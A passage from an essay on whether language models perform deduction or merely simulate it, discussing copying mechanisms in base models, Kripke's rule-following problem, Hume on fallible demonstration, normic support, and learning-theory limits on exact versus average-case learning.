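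The insufficiency claim is mainly about the guarantee, so it could be true even if some fallible systems perform deduction. But it also depends on whether a model that lacks a truth-preserving procedure gains one as it grows. If it does not, a higher score will not provide a structural guarantee. Whether this is true of any real model depends on how that model works.

### A mechanism that ignores validity

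*On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes how a system could produce valid conclusions by a process that takes no account of validity. It discusses base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further, and combines two mechanisms that earlier researchers had found in such models. One picks out the name that the text has not yet repeated, so it continues "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary". The other copies whatever followed a word the last time it appeared, so if "Harry Potter" has already occurred, it continues a new "Harry" with "Potter".

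Together, these mechanisms can complete an argument. They pick the unrepeated name and then copy the words that followed it:

| Premises | Conclusion by copying | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| If Mia cooked, then Leo washed up. Mia cooked. | Leo washed up. | Yes |
| Either Mia cooked, or Leo washed up. Mia did not cook. | Leo washed up. | Yes |
| If Mia cooked, then Leo washed up. Leo washed up. | Mia cooked. | No |
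| Either Mia cooked, or Leo washed up. Leo washed up. | Mia cooked. | No |

A system that only copied in this way would score 100% on a test made up of arguments like those in the first two rows. Adding arguments like those in the last two rows would show that the same system was only copying.

Chan and colleagues then tested 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 7,600 prompts that called for modus ponens, as in the first row of the table, and 7,600 that invited the fallacy in the third row. They always took the most likely token, so chance played no part in the answers. Most models gave the copied conclusion to most prompts of both kinds. Some did so less often, but Chan and colleagues attribute this to slips, such as a changed tense or a mixture of the two activities, rather than to recognition of the fallacy.

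This is what the extra premise would look like if it were true of a model. But the experiment shows only that the models' answers fit the copying explanation, since Chan and colleagues did not trace the two mechanisms inside the 13 models. They also argue that the invalid answers do not count as failed reasoning, because pretraining rewards likely text and not correct answers. For the same reason, they warn against extending the findings to models that developers later trained to answer correctly, which include today's chatbots. Wu's argument therefore needs separate evidence about chatbots.

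### Højer's version of premise 3

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, defends something close to premise 3 in mathematical terms. Højer treats a language model as a Markov kernel, here a function that takes a text of limited length and returns probabilities for what comes next. For a rule of inference such as modus ponens, Højer asks whether, for every text *x* and every conclusion *y* that the rule yields from *x*,

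P(*y* given *x*) ≥ 1 − δ

δ measures how imperfectly the model follows the rule, with 0 being perfect. Højer argues that training rewards a model for matching its data and does not enforce the rule. Any logical consistency is therefore a by-product of patterns in the data and is not guaranteed.

The condition is stricter than a success rate because it covers *every* text. A model could follow modus ponens 95% of the time and still fail completely on one text. But the formula works poorly for rules that allow several conclusions. From "it is raining", standard logic allows both "it is raining or it is Tuesday" and "it is raining or pigs can fly", and these can't both have a probability above one half. A better measure would be the total probability that the model gives to conclusions that do *not* follow.

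The comparison with a Markov kernel cannot settle the matter, because the program that chooses at random among sound rules is also a Markov kernel, as long as its proofs are short, and it gives invalid steps a probability of exactly zero. The training target doesn't settle it either, since training can produce a function with a property that it never explicitly enforced. Højer plans to train small models on artificial data with a controlled logical structure, which would be a more direct test.

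### An earlier version of the argument

Arkoudas made a similar case against GPT-4 in August 2023, when it was widely considered the most capable language model. Correct inferences on some problems don't excuse failures on others. Arkoudas wrote that nobody wants a bridge that is 90% likely to stand up, and that software needs sorting algorithms that work on every input.

Arkoudas tested GPT-4 on 21 reasoning problems and reported that it solved none. In one, GPT-4 had to find a case in which P implies Q, P is true of some object and Q is false of it. No such case exists, but GPT-4 answered with the number −2, taking P to be "is even" and Q to be "is positive". It wrote that even numbers are not always positive, and then wrote that its example met all the conditions.

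Arkoudas and Wu both consider the kinds of mistakes that models make as well as the success rate, and Wu makes the mistakes a separate argument. Arkoudas distinguished careless slips, which people correct when someone points them out, from mistakes that reveal a missing concept, and put GPT-4's errors in the second group. The argument from validity needs this kind of claim about the source of the errors.

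Arkoudas also doubted that anyone could settle the question for language models in general without testing them. Logicians have proved that no algorithm can correctly answer every question about what follows from what in standard logic. But Arkoudas accepted that this doesn't rule out a system that reasons as well as a trained engineer. It doesn't rule out a perfectly reliable system either, because a program can avoid wrong answers by sometimes giving no answer.

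The verdict on GPT-4 is now out of date. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested 24 models released from late 2024 onwards, using a program to check the proofs. On one of the easier tasks, writing proofs in simple propositional logic, GPT-4.1 scored 35% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%.

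A score of 94% is close to Wu's imagined 95%, and it does not show whether the model was following sound rules imperfectly or imitating familiar proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often write an invalid step in a proof but reject the same step when shown it on its own. This behavior doesn't clearly fit either of Arkoudas's groups. A model that rejects the step seems to have the relevant concept, at least in that setting, but did not apply it when writing the proof.

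## When a fallible system still counts as performing deduction

Wu writes that if only 95% of a system's inferences are valid, the system is "not performing deduction with a 5% error rate". The program with the faulty printer is one exception, because its errors occur after the reasoning ends. A system can also perform deduction despite errors in the reasoning itself, and some systems with perfect scores are not performing deduction at all.

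### Five cases

A pocket calculator adds column by column and carries where necessary. This is a simple kind of deduction, because the sum follows from the two numbers and the rules of addition. Anyone who studies the circuit can prove that it gives the right answer for any two numbers that fit on the display. Sometimes a stray particle flips a stored bit and the answer comes out wrong. The error rate measures how often something disturbs the circuit. It might be one in a million in an office and one in twenty beside a leaking reactor, but the calculator uses the same method in both places. Although a bit flip corrupts the calculation itself, it is still natural to say that the machine adds and occasionally fails.

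Suppose a tired logician infers "all A are B" from "some A are B", and 5% of her steps that night are invalid. Those errors result from fatigue. After a night's sleep, she spots the mistake when shown the line and names the fallacy. She reached her valid steps, including those from the same night, by applying rules she knows.

A lookup table can avoid all errors without performing deduction. A program could store ten thousand arguments that logicians have checked, answer "valid" when a question is on the list, and otherwise give no answer. It would have a structural guarantee, because the list would contain no invalid arguments, but the logicians would have done the deduction and the program would only look up their results. With a vocabulary of 1,000 nouns, the form of the whale argument alone has 1,000 × 999 × 998 instances, or about 997 million, and a single rule covers them all. People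 also memorise tables, such as the sums of single digits, but they combine the entries by a method that works for numbers they have never seen.

The table has the guarantee but doesn't perform deduction. The calculator performs deduction, but a user who sees only the display has no guarantee that a bit didn't flip this time. Wu's 95% system is supposed to lack both, but these two cases show that a system can lack one and still have the other.

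A success rate is evidence about the process that produced the answers, but it adds little once that process is known. Someone who tosses a coin to decide between "valid" and "invalid" has one chance in 1,048,576 of getting twenty questions right. If that happens, anyone who knows about the coin should still give the next answer a 50% chance of being right, while someone who doesn't know about it should conclude that the answers are almost certainly not guesses.

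The last case is a student who applies modus ponens correctly 95 times out of 100. This score is not enough to establish that the student is performing deduction, because students could get it in different ways. One student knows the rule but misreads one question in twenty. A second applies the rule only when the conclusion sounds believable, and five of the questions had strange conclusions. A third matches each question to a worked example in the textbook, and five questions resembled none of them. Only the first is clearly performing deduction with a 5% error rate. To tell the students apart, a teacher would have to look at which five answers were wrong, and perhaps set new questions.

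*Beyond Instruction Following* (2024) similarly distinguishes between triggering errors, in which a language model uses an irrelevant rule from those supplied, and execution errors, in which it picks the right rule but misapplies it. Execution errors are easier to reconcile with the view that the model has the rule.

### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a given occasion. A fluent speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) applies the distinction to language models, using "competence" for the internal capabilities a task requires and "performance" for observable behaviour.

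Wu uses the distinction to answer the objection that language models may roughly satisfy the four properties deduction needs, since they often reach correct deductive conclusions. Wu replies that correct answers don't demonstrate competence, because a system can reach them by retrieving familiar patterns. The lookup table and the guesser show that Wu is right.

But the distinction between competence and performance applies to both right and wrong answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can fail a test of a capacity it has or pass a test of one it lacks. A base model, for example, may assign a higher probability to the right completion even if it can't answer in the format the test requires. So it would be unfair to dismiss the 95 correct answers as mere performance and then treat the five wrong ones as proof of missing competence. Wu uses this reply only as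 support and relies mainly on the argument from validity and the kinds of mistakes models make. But the argument from validity also needs the distinction, because without it any bit flip would count as evidence that calculators can't add.

This distinction needs a limit, or a student who lacks a capacity could excuse every failure by claiming to have been distracted. *Deflating Deflationism* proposes that a failure shows that a system lacks a capacity only if no equally good explanation is consistent with the system having it. A good explanation should presumably name an interfering factor that we can detect separately from the errors, and removing that factor should remove the errors. Fatigue meets this standard for the logician, whose errors go away after sleep, but removing fatigue or any similar factor would not improve the guesser's answers.

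*How LLMs Might Think* (2026) argues that a mind can have a rule built into it even if the rule describes only a small percentage of what that mind does. The rest of its behavior would be systematic performance errors. The paper also notes that a built-in rule may be a bad one, such as inferring P from "if P then Q" and "Q". So even good evidence that a model follows rules would not show that it performs deduction.

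### Kripke on machines and error

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in a 1982 book about Wittgenstein that it is much harder than it looks to justify calling an answer an error. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers below 57 and now works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic says that the right answer is 5, because by "plus" this person has always meant "quus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* defines quus as a rule that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every past answer fits both rules, so the sceptic asks what fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus.

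An obvious reply, that they were disposed to answer 125, faces the problem that people's dispositions include their mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes someone who regularly forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If her dispositions settle which function she is computing, she has made no mistake, because she has correctly computed a different function, one without carrying.

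Kripke made the same argument about machines in a 1984 lecture, which Burgess reconstructs in *Kripke on Functionalism* (2016). Every physical computer sometimes malfunctions and eventually breaks, so none of them gives the right product for every pair of numbers. Saying that a machine multiplies if it would give the product whenever it wasn't malfunctioning doesn't solve the problem, because a machine malfunctions only relative to a program it is supposed to be running. Burgess describes "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below some enormous limit and zero otherwise. Whether a machine that gives zero above the limit is malfunctioning depends on whether it is a multiplier or a nultiplier. For a calculator, we can consult the designers' intentions, but we couldn't do that for an object that fell from the sky.

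Suppose a student infers "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P", unless the premises mention banks, in which case the student infers "not Q". If one question in twenty on a modus ponens test mentions banks, a student who follows this rule perfectly scores 95%. Someone who sees only the answers can describe them as modus ponens with a 5% error rate or as the bank rule with no errors. An error rate is always relative to a rule, and the answers alone do not determine which rule the student is following.

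Philosophers have proposed several solutions. Jared Warren's 2020 proposal, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to look at what a person answers in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, when she is clearheaded and not drunk or exhausted. This handles the case of the tired logician. The encyclopedia's objection is that someone who gives the sum in such situations could still mean something else by "plus" and be getting it wrong, and that this is hard to rule out without assuming that she means addition. David Lewis argued instead that addition is a more natural thing to mean than quaddition, which needs an extra clause. Modus ponens is more natural than the bank rule for the same reason, though critics doubt that naturalness makes sense for mathematical functions. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* defends the usual view of how physical systems compute functions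 against Kripke's charge of circularity.

Kripke's problem applies equally to people, so it gives no special reason to deny that machines perform deduction. It does undermine any test based only on answers. An engineer who opens a calculator can search for the extra circuitry that an exception for large numbers would need. Kripke's sceptic would ask why that circuitry counts as part of the program and not as a defect, but the engineer has still ruled out many hypotheses that fit the answers. The designers' intentions help less with a language model than with a calculator. Its developers want it to reason well, but training set the weights, so no blueprint specifies which rule a given part should carry out.

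In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to language models and conclude that success on any finite test does not establish that a model has acquired a rule. They suggest looking at how performance declines. A system that has the rule for addition should get gradually worse as numbers grow, because of limits on memory or precision. The models they examined were almost perfect at the lengths used in training, but their performance collapsed at longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range, but performance still collapsed beyond it.

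A sudden collapse in accuracy does not by itself show that a system lacks the rule, though a collapse at the edge of the training data is suspicious. A calculator with an eight-digit display fails abruptly at 99,999,999 + 1, but it is still an adding machine. A collapse suggests that the rule is missing when the limit comes from the range of examples the system has seen rather than from a lack of space.

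### Hume on demonstration

Hume thought that even the best mathematicians are fallible. He describes reason as "a kind of cause, of which truth is the natural effect", and adds that other causes can prevent this effect. So anyone who finishes a proof should consider how often they have gone wrong in the past, and Hume concludes that "all knowledge degenerates into probability". As evidence, he observes that mathematicians become more confident in a new proof each time they go over it, more confident still when their friends approve, and most confident when the whole learned world applauds. Their confidence could not have grown if the proof had already made them certain.

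Millican, in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, calls this the Uncertainty Argument and accepts it for ordinary calculations. His example is someone who has to solve a quadratic equation and will lose $1,000 if the answer is wrong. If this person has solved 95% of such equations correctly, they can reasonably pay up to $50 to insure against a mistake. The method for solving quadratics is perfectly reliable, and the 5% risk comes from the person using it.

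Hume then argues that the estimate of 95% is itself fallible, so we should lower our confidence again, and that each new estimate is fallible too, until no confidence remains. Millican calls this the Regress Argument and denies that reason obliges anyone to continue like this. Another round of checking makes sense only if there is new information to use, such as a record of how accurate one's past estimates of one's own reliability were. An older objection, going back to Thomas Reid, is that more reflection need not lower the probability. If the person's true reliability is equally likely to be 93% or 97%, the chance of a correct answer is still 95%.

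The Uncertainty Argument still holds, and it refutes one reading of Wu's claim. If a guarantee of validity means complete certainty that a particular inference is valid, people never have one for a long proof, so the lack of a guarantee in this sense can't distinguish deduction from a simulation of it.

But Hume doubts only whether the reasoner followed the rules, and he calls the rules themselves certain. If a person applied the method correctly, the answer is right, and we can check each step without already knowing the answer. A program that compares arguments with familiar ones has no similar guarantee. An argument can resemble a valid one and still be invalid, as the roses argument shows, and "if the program is right, it is right" is an empty guarantee. Hume's argument therefore makes the guarantee conditional on applying the method correctly. Wu's distinction still holds in that form,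 but it no longer makes any single answer certain.

### The human-error objection

People make many mistakes in deduction, and nobody concludes that they can't do it, so one objection is that machines shouldn't be held to a higher standard. Wu replies that the argument never required perfection from any system. Wu claims that reliable deduction needs representations with certain properties, and that systems without them fail in predictable ways. So the 5% error rate alone cannot be Wu's reason for saying that the system whose inferences are valid 95% of the time only simulates deduction.

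Wu then explains human mistakes with dual-process theory, which holds that people have fast, associative thinking (Type 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (Type 2). Deduction uses Type 2, and errors occur when Type 1 interferes. The roses argument, for example, feels right at first and looks wrong only after some effort. Wu cites studies in which people reason much better when they are careful and have had training in logic, and others in which people make worse deductions when a second task occupies their memory. On this account, people have access to the right kind of representation, but using it takes effort.

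This is the right kind of evidence, because the experimenters control the interfering factor and can identify it without looking at the errors. Without such evidence the reply would be circular, since one could blame any mistake on Type 1 thinking.

Models can undergo the same test, and the results are awkward for Wu. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", shuffled them, and asked whether one person was in front of another. The lists covered between 4 and 1,024 people. Each problem also had a second version with the same facts in different words, such as "Bob is behind Amy". OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lets users choose how much reasoning it writes before it answers:

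| Reasoning effort | Correct, original wording | Correct, reworded | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

If people's improvement with careful thought is evidence that they can perform deduction but sometimes fail to, then GPT-5.4's improvement is some evidence of the same thing. Wu could reply that the extra text only gives the model more chances to apply shortcuts. The task does allow a shortcut, because the questions were always about the two people at the ends of the line, and each of them appears in just one statement. If Amy appears only in the statement that she is in front of Bob, she must be at the front, and the model can skip the rest of the chain. But careful people may also be using better shortcuts. To treat the two cases differently, Wu needs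 separate evidence that human representations have the four properties, and Wu accepts that the brain studies support this only indirectly.

Jiang and Zhai do not credit the models with competence. They define a model as competent only if it is right about every version of every problem in the family, however large. This standard is useful for finding weaknesses, but a calculator would fail it if a single bit flip caused one wrong answer. A model that fails it is not perfectly reliable, but may still have the rule.

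The human-error objection shows only that a system can perform deduction and still make mistakes. The student who relies on worked examples also makes mistakes, so the objection does not establish that a fallible system is performing deduction.

### Errors that call for an explanation

A distinction from the philosopher Martin Smith's *What Else Justification Could Be* helps to sort these cases. Smith imagines a computer that picks its background colour at random each time it starts, with a one-in-a-million chance of red and blue otherwise. The owner switches it on and leaves the room without looking. Bruce, who knows nothing about the random choice, walks in and sees a blue screen. The owner's evidence makes blue 99.9999% likely. Bruce's evidence makes it less likely than that, since people occasionally hallucinate or misjudge colours in odd lighting. Yet Bruce seems entitled to say that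 the screen is blue, while the owner should say only that it almost certainly is.

Smith explains that the two would be wrong in different ways. If Bruce is wrong, something must have interfered, such as a hallucination or a coloured lamp, whereas if the owner is wrong, the one red number came up, which needs no more explanation than any other number. Evidence gives a claim what Smith calls "normic support" if the claim is true in the most normal situations in which the evidence is true. Normal here does not mean frequent. If roadworks delay Tim every day for months, it can still be true that he would normally be home by six, because each late arrival has a separate cause.

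A calculator that displays 182 for 13 × 14 gives that answer normic support, because if the answer were wrong, a flipped bit or some other fault would have to explain it. The tired logician's proofs have normic support for a similar reason. The guesser's answers never do, because the coin toss is enough to explain a wrong one. The roadworks also show why the 95% figure matters so little. Even if a machine beside a leaking reactor went wrong most of the time, each error would still be a malfunction.

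A version of Wu's claim about single cases therefore holds, because a truth-preserving process gives normic support to a particular answer and a success rate, however high, does not. But normic support is much weaker than a guarantee of validity. Suppose a calculator is wrong once in ten thousand answers because of bit flips, and a statistical system is wrong once in a million for no special reason. An engineer who needs one correct number should use the statistical system. Smith likewise acknowledges that Bruce runs a higher risk of error than the owner.

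In Smith's model, a conclusion has as much normic support as the weakest premise it depends on, whereas under Adams's theorem the premises' uncertainties can add up. If the same holds for the steps of a proof, a thousand-line proof by the tired logician has as much normic support as its weakest line, even if it very probably contains a mistake. Critics object that risks do add up. In *Privileged Worlds, Additivity and Maximal Risk*, Smith (2026) argues that reinterpreting the theory can partly avoid this criticism. Either way, normic support can't replace an estimate of how likely the proof is to be wrong.

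Kripke's problem also arises here, because saying that "something interfered" assumes we know which process was interrupted. In one sense, every computer error has an explanation. With fixed weights and no random sampling, a language model's weights and input determine its wrong answers just as they determine its right ones. Smith's distinction is useful here only if we can explain the error by a factor separate from the process that produces the right answers.

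### Which kind of error do language models make?

Some language model errors are plainly malfunctions, such as those caused by a server failure or a length limit that cuts off an answer. Sampling errors are less clear. For example, the software may happen to pick "invalid" for the whale argument even though the model gives "valid" a probability of 0.9. If the system is the network alone, its most probable answer was right and the random draw interfered. If the system includes the random draw, the error, like the red screen, is expected one time in ten and needs no special explanation.

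A wrong verdict on the roses argument is harder to excuse when no random sampling is involved. If a model accepts both the whale argument and the roses argument because they resemble familiar valid ones, the same process has produced a right answer and a wrong one without interference. Such a process can be expected to make errors of this sort, even if researchers can trace exactly how they arise.

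Jiang and Zhai found errors that look like this in GPT-4.1. When they replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" without changing the underlying orders, its accuracy fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. It also answered "yes" to 78% of the left-right questions, though "yes" was correct for only half. A change of vocabulary is not a disturbance like a stray particle, and a system that applied one ordering rule to both sets of words should not be affected so much. But the evidence isn't conclusive, because a separate bias towards "yes" might be interfering with a sound ability to order people. The models that reject their own faulty steps when shown them separately may also have an ability that something is blocking.

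GPT-5.4's near-perfect scores at high effort also fell. On problems with 2,048 people, it was right 94% of the time with the original wording and 65% with the reworded version. Jiang and Zhai report that no answers were cut off, so truncation does not explain the errors. They also changed how they presented the problems in this test, so the extra length may not be the only cause. To show that these errors are malfunctions, someone would have to find what lowered the score from 94% to 65% and show that it is separate from whatever produced the correct answers.

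## Average, worst-case and single-case guarantees, and what training on samples can give

GPT-5.4's accuracy on the longest lists depended heavily on how Jiang and Zhai worded the problems. A success rate on problems from one source does not determine how well the system will do on problems from other sources, or which of its answers are wrong.

### Three kinds of guarantee

An average guarantee limits the error rate over a distribution, which assigns each possible input a fixed probability. An example is "this model misjudges at most 5% of the syllogisms in this question bank". The guarantee no longer holds if someone takes questions from another bank or picks the hard ones more often.

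A worst-case guarantee covers every input of a stated kind. For example, long division gives the right answer for any two whole numbers with a nonzero divisor, however the numbers were chosen. A reasoner with a structural guarantee for a kind of inference has a worst-case guarantee for that kind.

A certificate covers a single output. If someone claims that 8,051 is not prime and adds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, the multiplication is a certificate. Anyone can check it, whether the factors came from a clever method or a lucky guess. But it gives no reason to trust what the same person says about 8,053. A formal proof that a proof checker has accepted is also a certificate of this kind.

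A worst-case guarantee implies a good average over every distribution, but a model can have a good average over one distribution and still fail on some inferences. Someone who must know whether a particular inference is valid needs a worst-case guarantee or a certificate for that inference, because the average doesn't show whether it is one of the errors.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that works for any model. It attaches to each output a list of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%, so it can look as if it supplies certificates. Suppose a model judges arguments, and logicians have already established the correct verdicts on 999 of them.

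1. For each of the 999 arguments, compute a misfit score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct verdict.
2. Sort the scores and take the 950th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new argument, list every verdict whose misfit score is at or below the threshold. The list may contain "valid", "invalid", both or neither.

If the new argument comes from the same source as the other 999, the misfit score of its correct verdict is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest, and when it is, the correct verdict is on the list.

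That 95% is an average over arguments, even though conformal prediction gives a separate list for each one. Suppose one argument in twenty from this source resembles the roses argument, and the model confidently accepts all of them. The method could leave the correct verdict off the list for every one of these, include it for all the others, and still have 95% coverage. The guarantee also no longer holds if new arguments come from a different source.

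### Expected loss and worst-case loss

*Beyond Statistical Learning*, by György, Lattimore, Lazić and Szepesvári of Google DeepMind, works out mathematically how far apart the average and the worst case can be. A training method receives examples, each consisting of an input and its correct label, and returns a rule for labelling inputs. The loss on an input is 0 if the rule labels it correctly and 1 if not. Statistical learning tries to make the expected loss small:

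L(rule) = average loss over inputs drawn from the distribution

Exact learning, which the computer scientist Dana Angluin introduced in 1988, tries to make the worst-case loss small:

L\*(rule) = largest loss on any input

L\* is 0 if the rule is right about every input and 1 if it is wrong about even one. It equals the rule's highest expected loss across all distributions, because a distribution can put all its weight on one input the rule gets wrong.

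György and colleagues argue that reliable deduction requires the second aim. The developers of a general-purpose system can't know what distribution their users' questions will follow, and the right answer to a well-posed reasoning problem doesn't depend on that distribution. When a new benchmark exposes failures, developers add training data to try to fix them, and then the cycle repeats. György and colleagues see this cycle as a symptom of pursuing the first aim while wanting the second.

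The first aim, a low average error, takes relatively few examples. A linear classifier multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total reaches a threshold, as the artificial neuron for "and" does. Suppose the inputs are strings of d binary digits and some linear classifier labels them all correctly. Then roughly d² random examples, times a logarithmic factor, are enough to bring the average error below 1/d, whatever distribution the examples are drawn from. For 100 digits, about 10,000 examples out of about 10³⁰ possible inputs are enough for an error rate below 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

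The second aim can require far more examples than anyone could process. György and colleagues compare a rule that answers 1 only when every digit is 0 with a rule that always answers 0. For inputs of d binary digits, the two rules disagree on only one of the 2ᵈ possible inputs. Until that input appears in the training sample, both rules produce the same training data, so no method can tell them apart. If the inputs are uniformly random, reliably identifying the right rule takes a number of examples proportional to 2ᵈ. With 100 digits, processing 2¹⁰⁰ examples at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

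A more general theorem covers any set of candidate rules and any distribution. Let p be the smallest probability with which two of the rules disagree on a random input. With fewer than 1/(2p) examples, every training method has at least a 1 in 4 chance of failing on at least one of the rules. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take the two rules that disagree least. The chance that n examples all miss the inputs on which they disagree is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − np. If n is below 1/(2p), this is more than one half.
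2. When the examples all miss, both rules produce the same training data. The method then returns the same result in both cases, and the result is wrong for at least one of the two rules.
3. The two probabilities of failure therefore add up to more than one half, so at least one of them is more than a quarter.

This proof doesn't depend on the size of the model. If the sample doesn't contain the information needed to distinguish two rules, no model can extract it, however large. More data would help, but the amount needed can grow exponentially with the length of the input.

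### Two rules that differ only on ties

The difficulty in the example with the single exceptional input is unsurprising, because one of the two labels almost never occurs. György and colleagues give a second example in which both labels are common. Each input is a pair of numbers, and the rule is either "the first is at least as large as the second" or "the first is larger than the second". Both rules are linear classifiers, about half of all pairs satisfy each one, and they differ only when the two numbers are equal.

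Suppose each number has 20 binary digits. There are then 1,048,576 possible values, so a random pair is a tie about once in a million. The chance that 100,000 random examples include at least one tie is

1 − (1 − 1/1,048,576)^100,000 ≈ 9%

In the other 91% of cases, the data fit both rules. A model that settles on the wrong rule will score 99.9999% on new random pairs but get every tie wrong. A training set needs about 4.8 million examples to have a 99% chance of including a tie. That is feasible, but with 64-digit numbers, ties occur only once in 18 quintillion random pairs.

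Ties are rare in random data but common elsewhere, for instance when two bidders offer the same round sum or a pupil scores exactly the pass mark. The tiny average error therefore gives little assurance to a user whose inputs are not uniformly random.

A training method could still get the right rule by luck, if it favoured "at least as large" over "larger". Another theorem limits this luck for symmetric methods. For example, flipping all the labels in a standard neural network's training data flips the answers it learns to give. If the input digits are rearranged in the same way throughout, a simple feedforward network learns the same rule on the rearranged digits. Together these symmetries make the two comparison rules equivalent for such a network. Exchanging the two numbers turns "the first is at least as large as the second" into "the second is at least as large as the first", and flipping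 the labels then gives "the first is larger than the second".

A method with both symmetries can't favour one of these rules, so the theorem applies to each target rule, provided that the distribution has the same symmetries. If some symmetry turns the target into a rule that disagrees with it with probability p, then a method given fewer than 1/(2p) examples misses the target at least a quarter of the time. For 20-digit numbers, 1/(2p) is 524,288.

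Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, treat each position differently, so exchanging the two numbers is not one of their symmetries. But György and colleagues report a similar result for them, which holds because a transformer treats no token as special before training. Swapping all the 0s and 1s reverses the order of any two numbers, so if the labels are flipped too, one rule again becomes the other.

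### Logic problems from two sources

The same gap appears in logic. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT, a 2018 transformer, on problems about adjectives. A typical problem gives the facts "Alice is smart" and "Alice is cautious" and the rule "If smart and cautious, sad", then asks whether Alice is sad. Each problem uses between 5 and 30 adjectives and up to 120 rules, and takes at most six steps of reasoning. *Symbolic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Van den Broeck, 2024) puts the number of possible problems at about 10³⁶⁰.

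A simple algorithm, forward chaining, solves them all. It looks for a rule whose conditions are among the known facts, adds the rule's conclusion to the facts, and repeats. Zhang and colleagues worked out by hand a set of weights that makes BERT carry out this algorithm, roughly one step per layer. The resulting model solved every problem of up to ten steps. So BERT can represent the right algorithm, and any failure to learn it must have another cause.

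They then generated training problems in two ways. The "rules first" method picks facts and rules at random and works out what follows. The "labels first" method decides at random which adjectives are true of Alice and then picks facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any problem in the whole space. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
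|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

On problems from the other source, accuracy fell almost to chance at some depths. Training on a mixture of both sources didn't solve the problem. A model trained that way did well on the mixture, but its accuracy on six-step problems was 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the labels-first method so that conclusions tended to have more alternative proofs.

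Zhang and colleagues traced part of the failure to the number of rules. Adding a rule to a problem can never make a provable statement unprovable, so problems with more rules are more likely to have the answer "true". Among rules-first problems with 80 rules, the answer was "true" 92.7% of the time. A model can use the number of rules to predict the answer without applying any of them. After the researchers rebalanced the training data so that the number of rules was no longer a clue in most problems, accuracy on six-step problems from the other source rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

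There are too many such clues to remove them all. The number of facts and the average number of conditions per rule are also clues. Balancing the answers for just one combination of values of these three clues would have required generating at least 55.6 times as many problems. The clues follow from the nature of logical consequence, not from careless data collection.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. The experiment is strong evidence that it had not learned the full algorithm, because the correct answer to a problem doesn't depend on how the problem was generated. But the model trained on rules-first problems still scored 99.3% on two-step problems from the other source. That score would also fit a model that can chain a couple of steps and relies on clues for longer problems. Zhang and colleagues reply that accuracy fell short of 100% on these shallow problems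 too, even when they came from the source used in training.

### Writing out the steps, and unlearning them

BERT had to answer directly, whereas current reasoning models write out intermediate steps first. György and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ten-layer transformer that generates text. They trained one version to answer directly and another to write out the steps of forward chaining before answering. Given the fact "frail" and the rule "If frail then grumpy", the second version writes down the rule, adds "grumpy" as a new fact and then answers.

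György and colleagues trained both versions only on rules-first problems. The version that wrote out its steps had an accuracy of 1.0 on new rules-first problems and 0.999 on labels-first ones. They attribute the gain to the change of task. The model only has to find the next rule that applies, instead of fitting several steps into one pass through the network, so a clue such as the number of rules is much less useful.

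They still don't count this as exact learning, since the model made errors on labels-first problems. The perfect score on the other source doesn't establish a worst-case guarantee either, because the evaluation used 2,048 random problems, and a system with a true error rate of 0.15% has about a 5% chance of answering them all correctly.

Van den Broeck, who also worked on the BERT experiments, reported in his 2024 talk that when a model starts with the hand-built weights that solve every problem, ordinary training by gradient descent makes it unlearn the correct algorithm. He gave no figures and said that the researchers did not understand why this happens.

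György and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the training penalty, which is above zero whenever the model gives the correct token a probability below 1. Training therefore keeps adjusting the weights even when the most probable answer is always correct. For linear classifiers, these adjustments lead towards the maximum-margin classifier, whose dividing line is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. In the number-comparison problem, this is usually the wrong rule unless the training examples are very numerous or well chosen.

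A penalty that only counted wrong answers would not change perfect weights. But it is hard to train with, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count the same, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. György and colleagues also simulated training on a small, well-chosen set of pairs that singles out the right comparison rule. Training eventually found the rule, but the time needed rose steeply with the length of the numbers.

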